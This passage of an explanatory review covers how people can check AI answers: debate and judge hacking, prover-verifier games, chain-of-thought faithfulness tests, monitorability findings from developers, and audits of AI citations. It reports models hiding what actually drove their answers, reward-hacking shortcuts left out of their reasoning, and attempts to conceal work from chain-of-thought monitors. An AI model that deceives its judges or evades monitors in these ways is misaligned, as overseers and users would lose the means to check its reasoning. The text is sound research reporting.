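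One reader objected that Bob could use all the errors that ε allows on the few answers that Alice's argument needs, and asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggested method is to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. This would give a practical value for ε but would not show that judges err that rarely.

Juries are another possible solution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, which they call judge hacking, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 87% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is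 right only 70% of the time. If a question misleads most people, so that each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of seven independent jurors is right just 29% of the time, and a larger jury would be right even less often.

Debate can show the judge the crucial flaw, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that this helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

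### Equilibrium in prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games train the verifier as well as the prover. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced them in 2021 in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true.

The theory concerns the game's equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. In the desired equilibrium, the verifier accepts only valid proofs, so the prover does best by supplying one whenever it can. But the game also has a useless equilibrium, in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. Neither player has a reason to change strategy, because the verifier would ignore even a valid proof and can learn nothing from noise.

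The equilibrium the players reach can depend on who commits first. Suppose the prover goes first and sends the same message for true and false claims. If most claims are true, the verifier's best response is to accept everything, which is the best possible result for the prover. If the verifier goes first, the prover will look for any weakness in its rule, so the verifier does best to choose a rule that deception can't beat. A rule that accepts valid proofs and nothing else is optimal for the verifier, if one exists.

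Prover-estimator debate needs the opposite order, with Alice committing first, because the proof builds Bob's strategy as a response to hers. Both theorems describe an equilibrium, which real training may not reach. In the prover-verifier game, the guarantee covers only the trained verifier, not the person who later reads the solution.

### When the verifier is a person

Zhang and colleagues consider a fallible person questioning a model that sometimes answers badly. Their main example is a conference organiser whose chatbot claims its schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once. In each round, she draws a requirement at random, asks the chatbot for the relevant entries and compares them with her records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough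 have passed.

She may also ask for explanations, but they don't count as evidence. Her verdict depends only on the checks, so she doesn't need to know how the chatbot produced the schedule or whether its account of its reasoning is faithful.

The guarantees use three numbers:

- q is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim.
- c is the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly.
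- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, every botched check passes a false claim. The chance that a false claim passes one round is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person multiplies the values of q̄ for the checks that have passed and accepts the claim once the product is at most her target, δ. The first error bound is that her chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the model does. The second is that, if the model is honest, her chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all the rounds she needs.

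With Freivalds' check, q is 0.5. For someone who performs 95% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.525, and five passed rounds cap the chance of false acceptance at 4%. But even if the model always answers adequately, the second bound guarantees only a 77% chance that a correct product passes all five rounds. To guarantee 90%, she would have to perform about 98% of checks correctly.

Schedules are much harder to check with random checks, because a conflict shows up only if the organiser happens to pick it. With 100 requirements and a person who performs 90% of checks correctly, more than 300 random checks must pass to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, while going through the whole list once would take only 100. Freivalds' check avoids this problem by combining all the entries in a row, so a single error has a good chance of affecting the result.

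Splitting a review into small checks can help if each part is much easier than the whole. Zhang and colleagues compare someone who multiplies two matrices directly with someone who spends the same total effort on five Freivalds checks. Under their assumptions, the bound on false acceptance is 6.2% for direct multiplication, which misses a 5% target, and 3.3% for the five checks. The five checks also accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But direct multiplication meets the target too if its assumed mental load is halved. Nobody has measured these loads in people.

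The bounds also have to hold throughout the conversation, even when the model words its answers to make mistakes more likely, so a person's average success rate isn't enough to establish c. Asking probing questions counts as a check only if someone knows how often it would expose a false claim. In one of the paper's simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 could challenge Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any way on very hard exam questions. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without any revision, and 25% of its right ones.

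The gabapentin patient can't use this method because she has no complete list of what would make her dose safe.

### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean give the strongest guarantee. Lean checks every step of a proof by the same rules, so someone with no mathematical training can use it to confirm that a proof is valid, even if the proof came from an untrusted AI system and is far too long for anyone to read. The user has to trust the software, but doesn't need an opposing debater or a skilled judge.

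She also has to trust that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Familiar symbols can have unexpected meanings in a formal language. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to check their 2023 debate theorem about judges who disagree. In the Lean version, the protocol gets its random numbers from outside, whereas in the printed version the two debaters generate them together. The constants also differ, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". These differences may be harmless, but someone who knows only that Lean accepted "the theorem" wouldn't know about them.

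In July 2026, a new version of the prover-estimator paper fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error was in the definition of stability, which limited changes in the *conditional* probabilities of the smaller claims (the chance that one is true given the others). The corrected definition limits changes in their *marginal* probabilities (the chance that each is true on its own).

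Proof assistants can help find gaps of this kind. The paper's acknowledgments credit Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof. But Lean can't check whether a definition captures what people mean by an argument that survives small doubts. Most non-experts couldn't either, since the two definitions differ by a single technical word.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could use Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate to settle the parts that depend on uncertain evidence. Lean could confirm that the patient's dose follows from a kidney-function estimate and a dosing rule, but she would still need a pharmacist to tell her whether it was the right rule for someone taking six other drugs.

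## Tests of whether displayed reasoning reports how the answer was reached

Below the gabapentin patient's dose, the chatbot describes a calculation based on her kidney function. It may have reached the dose that way, or it may have repeated a figure from her question and then written a calculation that led to it. The explanation could look the same to her in either case. Researchers test for the difference mainly by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

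### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
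4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

One hint said that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed a certain option was right. Each of the 12 models answered 498 questions with this hint, and they switched to the professor's option in 2,034 of the 5,976 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning relied on the professor's view in 53.9% of these cases, or about 1,096. In the other 938 or so, the reader would have seen reasoning that argued for a wrong answer without relying on the hint that had changed the model's answer.

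Young used five hints that added text to the question. One claimed that the model had picked a given option in an earlier conversation, and another claimed that someone had obtained the answer key without authorisation. Across all five, the models switched answers in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning relied openly on the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). This share, which researchers call the faithfulness rate, was lowest for the earlier-conversation hint (35.5%) and highest for the answer-key hint (79.4%).

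The faithfulness rate excludes cases where the model resisted the hint, so it doesn't measure how often a user would see a wrong answer with an undisclosed cause. Qwen3.5-27B had a faithfulness rate of 68.3%, compared with 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, but it also followed hints about twice as often. On roughly 14% of hinted questions, each model switched its answer without explaining why in its reasoning.

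The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer from a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025. By Young's account, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that Sonnet applied a broader definition of acknowledgment.

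The scoring method matters as much as the hints. Young also scored the same cases by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and sending any reasoning without them to a panel of three models. By this method, the reasoning acknowledged the professor in 97.3% of cases instead of 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the argument didn't depend on the professor's opinion. A model might write that a professor favours option C, add that it will work the problem out for itself, and then argue for C. That text at least alerts the reader to the professor's opinion, although it misdescribes how the opinion affected the answer.

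The choice of method also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by Sonnet's judgment and first by the word search and panel. Young had no human labels to settle which method was right.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. In a study that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is general, displayed reasoning may omit the sources of an answer most often when the answer is right.

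### From the reasoning to the answer

All these rates are for the raw chain of thought, which most users never see. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for hint words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint, though in a few of them the hint was only a reordering of the options.

| Where the hint words appeared | Cases | Share |
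|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would have found no trace of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The models differed greatly, and openness in the reasoning didn't carry over to the answer:

| Model | Reasoning relies on the hint (Sonnet's judgment) | Hint words in the reasoning only |
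|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the second-highest faithfulness rate of the 12 models, yet none of its 819 answers contained a hint word. Seed-1.6-Flash has a fairly low figure in the last column partly because its reasoning often contained no hint words, so a low figure there isn't always a good sign.

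These figures probably overstate the gap between reasoning and answer. The search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. The prompt also asked only for a choice of option, so the models had little reason to mention anything else in their answers. A user who asked for an explanation might get more. Still, each of the 12 models omitted some of its reasoning from its answers, and the answers almost never included something missing from the reasoning.

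### Changing the reasoning

In the second kind of test, the tester alters a finished chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. The model then answers from the changed text, and the tester compares the new answer with the old one. Lanham and colleagues made all three kinds of change with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied widely across tasks.

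Suppose a chatbot's reasoning puts the patient's kidney function at 28 and then picks a dose for severe impairment. A tester changes the 28 to 68 and lets the model finish. If the dose stays the same, the written estimate probably didn't determine it, although the model may have corrected the 68 because it didn't fit the blood test. If the dose changes, the written estimate affects it, but something the text never mentions could affect it too.

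Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, and match a test to each:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Hint tests can reveal this.
- Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Truncating or altering the text can reveal this.
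- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning can reveal this, because the model then does worse.

A model can pass one test and fail another, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results for a set of tests.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) truncated the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict which of four options the model would choose. They also made the model answer immediately. Finally, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the original model had committed to an answer.

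On MMLU, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader model caught up much later. On GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the probe and the reader differed in their pace of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the hard questions.

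Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy. So on an easy question, most of the reasoning a user could read may come after the answer is already predictable. Larger DeepSeek models reached that point earlier on the same questions.

Part of the gap comes from the design, because the reader model could decline to name an answer while the probe always had to pick one. A model that guessed early and then checked its guess would also produce this pattern, and the check can be worth reading. Some passages did reflect real changes. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, although not reliably at the same moment. A summary of the reasoning might leave out such passages.

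### What developers reported in 2026

Developers also care whether displayed reasoning is accurate, because they want to catch models that misbehave. They run a second model, called a monitor, to read the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what the model did and why. Some of the developers' tests are directly relevant to people who read answers.

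OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decrease among the most important facts about the launch. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes little or none, which leaves the monitor without the evidence it needs. Most of the gap closes when both models write longer chains of similar length.

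In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale, so the monitor had trouble detecting the influence. The gabapentin patient would be in this situation if she wrote that she thinks her dose is fine. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The open-weight models in Young's study showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the hint in their reasoning but not in their answers.

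Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about the form or content of their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chains were roughly 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. That text is plainly not an explanation, but it shows that Astra can answer a factual question correctly without writing out any of the work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

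The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, and its results appear in the same system card. The institute could generally follow the raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. OpenAI's interface for developers didn't always return a summary of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reported problems, according to Davies and Bearman's audit of what the three companies had published up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's, especially about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Scores in its system cards show that unfaithful thinking persists, though there is less of it in the company's more powerful models. Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than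 an earlier version when given the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but called the reasoning legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

Google DeepMind also found that, after adjusting for length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only weakly reassuring if Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, is right that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more such control than any other current model. Cheng also quotes a warning from Google DeepMind's report on Argon about a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. As the model learned to earn reward through shortcuts instead of doing the tasks properly, the share of shortcuts it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run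 without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

No one can rank the three companies from these statements, because each company measured different things in different ways. Davies and Bearman found that none of them publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports.

### Whether unfaithful reasoning is still informative

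Researchers disagree about what the failures mean. Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a coherent chain of thought doesn't explain an answer unless it reflects how the model reached that answer. Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers Barez's team surveyed treated written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable, and the share was higher in fields such as medicine.

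Written reasoning on easy questions may play no part in producing the answer, but *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment team, argues that this doesn't carry over to tasks that take a lot of reasoning. If a model can't do a task correctly without writing out steps, those steps should be informative. Emmons and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 and found that models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks.

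The contrast Boppana and colleagues found between MMLU and GPQA Diamond fits this view, as does an experiment in the Astra system card. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming task and hide the answers in the code. Astra solved problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work.

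Hint tests cover a different case, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any working. The argument from necessity therefore gives no reason to expect the text to mention the hint. Both sides can be right about the same chain of thought, since a model might need every line of a long calculation and still leave out why it preferred one starting assumption to another. Even when a model needs to write out its working, the words may not describe the computation, as the second failure on Davies and Bearman's list shows.

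How many tasks the argument covers depends on how much models can do without written reasoning, which is increasing. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol can solve 3.6-minute mathematics problems half the time and Astra can solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, although some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Working out a dose from a blood test and a prescribing table is short by that standard. If the result carries over from mathematics, the patient's chatbot doesn't need to write out the calculation it shows her, but a model would still need to write out the steps of a long proof.

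Displayed reasoning is most likely to reflect how the model reached its answer when the question is hardest, which is also when a non-expert is least able to follow it.

### Faithful reasoning and checkable reasoning

Reasoning sometimes helps a checker even when it misreports how the model reached its answer, and a fully accurate report might not help. Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is prime, and a hint in the question gives its factors as 83 and 97. The model copies them but writes that it found them by trial division. Anyone with a calculator can still confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, so the number isn't prime. Similarly, a proof that the software checker Lean accepts is valid even if the model stumbled on it or took it from a textbook.

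A model can also report its reasoning exactly and still be wrong. If it calculates a dose with the wrong formula for kidney function and shows that formula, an expert could spot the error. A patient who doesn't know which formula is right could follow every step and still accept the wrong dose.

Li and colleagues tested whether evidence for one property can substitute for evidence of the other. Their first study used DeepSeek-14B's analyses of possible security flaws in code. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with the reasoning step of identifying a flaw, and suppressed that pattern. The model then changed its verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The step also disappeared from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. This is modest evidence that the stated step was connected to the answer, and the result for verdicts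 had only borderline statistical significance.

The jury of AI models that accepted the mistaken argument about null characters was judging these analyses. Even with a reference answer, it matched the human verdict on DeepSeek-14B's analyses only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury could have done better. The jury's failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful, because comparing an analysis with a reference answer doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. Longer or more candid reasoning might not have helped the jury.

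In the second study, Li and colleagues added an expert's endorsement of a wrong option to factual questions. In a balanced set of 22 cases, an AI monitor identified every answer that the endorsement had changed. But the monitor had the correct answers, and a rule that compared only the final answers would have done equally well. The reasoning mentioned the endorsement in 73% of the cases examined. All seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model where the endorsement took effect failed, so the researchers couldn't test whether those mentions described its real influence. The study therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful or unfaithful.

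Li and colleagues apply the result to a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. Their evidence would support using the monitor to flag answers swayed by an appeal to authority, in cases like those they tested, but it wouldn't support showing students the reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

A reader most needs faithful reasoning for the steps she can't check herself. The patient can redo the division in her paragraph whether or not the chatbot did it, but she can't judge the choice between two formulas for kidney function. If the chatbot picked one because she had written that she didn't want a lower dose, she would learn that only from a faithful account.

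## How citations are produced, and audits of whether they hold up

The gabapentin patient's chatbot puts three links under her dose. They look like a record of where the dose came from, but that depends on how the system produced them. Most systems that search the web work in five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The system turns her question into search queries. If it leaves out her kidney disease, the later steps will find a dose for someone else.
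2. A search engine retrieves pages. Some may be out of date or written to sell something.
3. The system selects passages to give the model. It may pick a dosing table and miss the footnote about kidney function.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages. It may misread a passage, or fill a gap with something it learned in training.
5. The model, or a separate program, attaches citations to sentences. It may attach a page about the right drug that doesn't give the dose.

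Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, object that each existing test measures only one part of this process, so they built a dataset that follows citations from the user's question through the retrieved page to the answer.

### Citing while writing, citing afterwards and quoting

Some systems give the model passages before it writes, and the model adds a citation marker as it finishes each claim. Others let the model write first, then search for pages that match the text. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents retrieve them before the model writes, and 18% search afterwards.

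Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly using one small open model. On one set of open-ended questions, citing afterwards covered 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for citing while writing. On single factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). Retrieval made the biggest difference, raising the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77% on those factual claims.

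Adding citations after an answer is written has a drawback for anyone checking it, because the search is for pages that agree with the answer. If the dose it gives a patient is a common mistake, the page she is shown may repeat that mistake.

A model can also copy a short quote from the source beside each claim, so the reader doesn't have to search a long page. A simple program can confirm that the quote is real. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models on 222 invented clinical questions, using four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partially supported nearly all the rest. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

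The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the same guideline sections. When the researchers searched those sections for better quotes, Opus 5's share rose to 85.1%, so the model had usually read enough to support its claim but quoted too little. For example, a patient might read that she should halve her dose and take it at night, next to a genuine quote that mentions only halving it.

### Five questions about a citation

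A citation can pass some of these tests and fail others:

- Does the source exist?
- Does the link open?
- Does the page support the sentence?
- Is the page itself right?
- Did the model use the page, or attach it later?

Early chatbots without web search often invented titles and authors. Invented sources now seem much rarer in answers from models that search, but they still get into print. *Fabricated citations*, a Columbia University study, compared 97.1 million references in biomedical papers with the official records. One paper in 277 published in early 2026 cited a work that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The sharpest rise came as AI writing tools spread, though the timing doesn't prove that AI produced any particular reference.

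A link to a real source may still fail because the page has moved or the site charges for access. It may also open the wrong page.

Models are much better at citing papers that exist than at citing papers that support their claims. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three open-weight models answered unsolved biomedical questions and gave 4,649 citations to real papers. An AI judge found that 37.4% of these papers supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support deeper in the papers.

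A cited page can fully support a sentence and still be wrong, as an old dosing table would be. The patient can check whether the page supports the sentence by reading carefully, but to judge whether the page is right, she needs to know the subject or trust the publisher. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied which publishers Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, cite for health questions. Commercial health sites appeared more often among the Overviews' citations than among the top ordinary results, and hospital and government sites appeared less often.

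Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited page supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and searches its documents for one that mentions Berlin. If it cites a page that names the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the page is about Berlin's nightlife instead, the citation is also incorrect. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

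van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for what makes it cite. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs. One important signal was that a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. When they amplified the components involved in citing, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had been missing, and its answers hardly changed. In this model, at least, the decision to cite is partly separate from the work of finding the answer.

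As with displayed reasoning, an unfaithful citation can still help a reader who is able to judge the page herself.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers often summarise citation support with two numbers, defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. Recall is calculated over every statement about the world, including obvious and uncited ones. For precision, if two cited pages support a statement only when read together, both citations count as supporting it.

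Suppose the chatbot gives the patient five sentences with six citations, A to F:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin treats nerve pain. | A supports it | Yes |
| The kidneys remove it, and it can cause dizziness. | B supports the first half, C the second | Yes |
| Doctors lower the dose for people with weak kidneys. | D supports it, E is about another drug | Yes |
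| Your dose is within the range for your kidney function. | F gives the range for healthy kidneys | No |
| Your dose is safe with your other prescriptions. | None | No |

Citation recall = 3/5 = 60%

Citation precision = 4/6 ≈ 67%

Pages A, B, C and D count towards precision, and E and F don't. Reporting both precision and recall makes it harder for a chatbot to game them. A chatbot that cited page A correctly and gave no citations for the other four sentences would have 100% precision but only 20% recall. One that cited dozens of pages for every sentence might have high recall but very low precision.

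Both measures give every sentence equal weight, so this answer scores 60% on its background facts even though the two sentences that answer the patient's question have no support.

### Audits of search tools and assistants

Liu and colleagues used these measures in the first large audit of AI search products. In early 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had people judge the responses. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Responses that people rated more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that systems which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but included material that didn't answer the question.

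*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of whether AI search tools can trace a passage to its source. The Tow Center gave eight tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers, making 1,600 queries in all, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in its first three results. Yet more than 60% of the tools' citations were inaccurate, according to *How Accurate Are Large Language Models at Citing Medical Literature?*, an article for clinicians. Paid chatbots gave more confident wrong answers than their free versions. The test did not check whether a source supports a claim.

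The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to the same 30 news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

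Much of the sourcing figure comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% across the other three assistants. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Other assistants had different faults. Perplexity, for example, listed nine links for a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three, and the unused links included an article about a mumps outbreak.

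The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it normally is. The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters whose pages it hadn't linked to. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat their content.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the source of news reports that about one claim in nine in AI Overviews lacks support. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches, collected 7,583 overviews and split them into single claims. An AI model compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another on 1.4% of them. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission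 orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because Xu and colleagues couldn't check posts and videos on social media. They estimate that about 5.3% of claims would still be unsupported if those sources backed every claim they might have. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers saved them.

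Agnoli and colleagues audited the same product in September 2026 and got a much worse result:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, about half on sport | 3,611 health questions, many long and detailed |
| What they counted | All claims | Statements with a citation attached |
| Pages they checked | Every page the overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |
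| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a small open model |
| Share supported | 89.0% | 47.1% |

The subject alone doesn't explain the gap, because 94.8% of the health claims in the earlier audit had support, though these came from only 74 overviews. The later audit used harder questions, and its judge was stricter than people were. After correcting for the judge's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of cited statements had support, give or take about 12 percentage points. In one overview, a parent whose child had bumped their head read that the child should stay awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

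Another fifth of all statements in the later audit were factual claims with no citation. Liu and colleagues' definition of recall counts such claims as failures. Counting them that way here would lower the share supported from 47.1% to about 33%, or from 56.7% to about 40% with the correction.

### An audit of medical references

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a test by Shin and colleagues of the references in AI-written medical reviews. Three models with web search wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics, and the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

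Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers. In 77%, the reference gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article. A reader who follows the number reaches the wrong paper, but the intended paper may or may not support the sentence. An AI-based checking method caught 60 of 62 faulty references in a test set, with few false alarms, so software may catch most errors of this kind before a reader sees them.

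### Why the figures don't form a trend

Liu and colleagues found that 51.5% of sentences were supported in their 2023 audit, while Xu and colleagues found that 89.0% of claims were supported in theirs in 2026. The higher figure is not clear evidence of progress, because the audits covered different products and questions and counted support differently.

The measured rate of unsupported content depends on whether an audit counts individual claims or whole responses. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, but in the same data about 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. An earlier medical audit by Wu and colleagues found that 50–90% of responses from seven models weren't fully supported by their sources, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked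 support. Xu and colleagues mistakenly cite the 50–90% figure as a share of statements rather than responses.

Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four assistants with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. The assistants named a Canadian news source in only 28% of responses, but when asked for sources, they did so in 74% to 97%, depending on the assistant. In *Med-V1* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced the most supported claims when asked for references in Vancouver style, a common medical format, and the fewest when asked for bare article identifiers.

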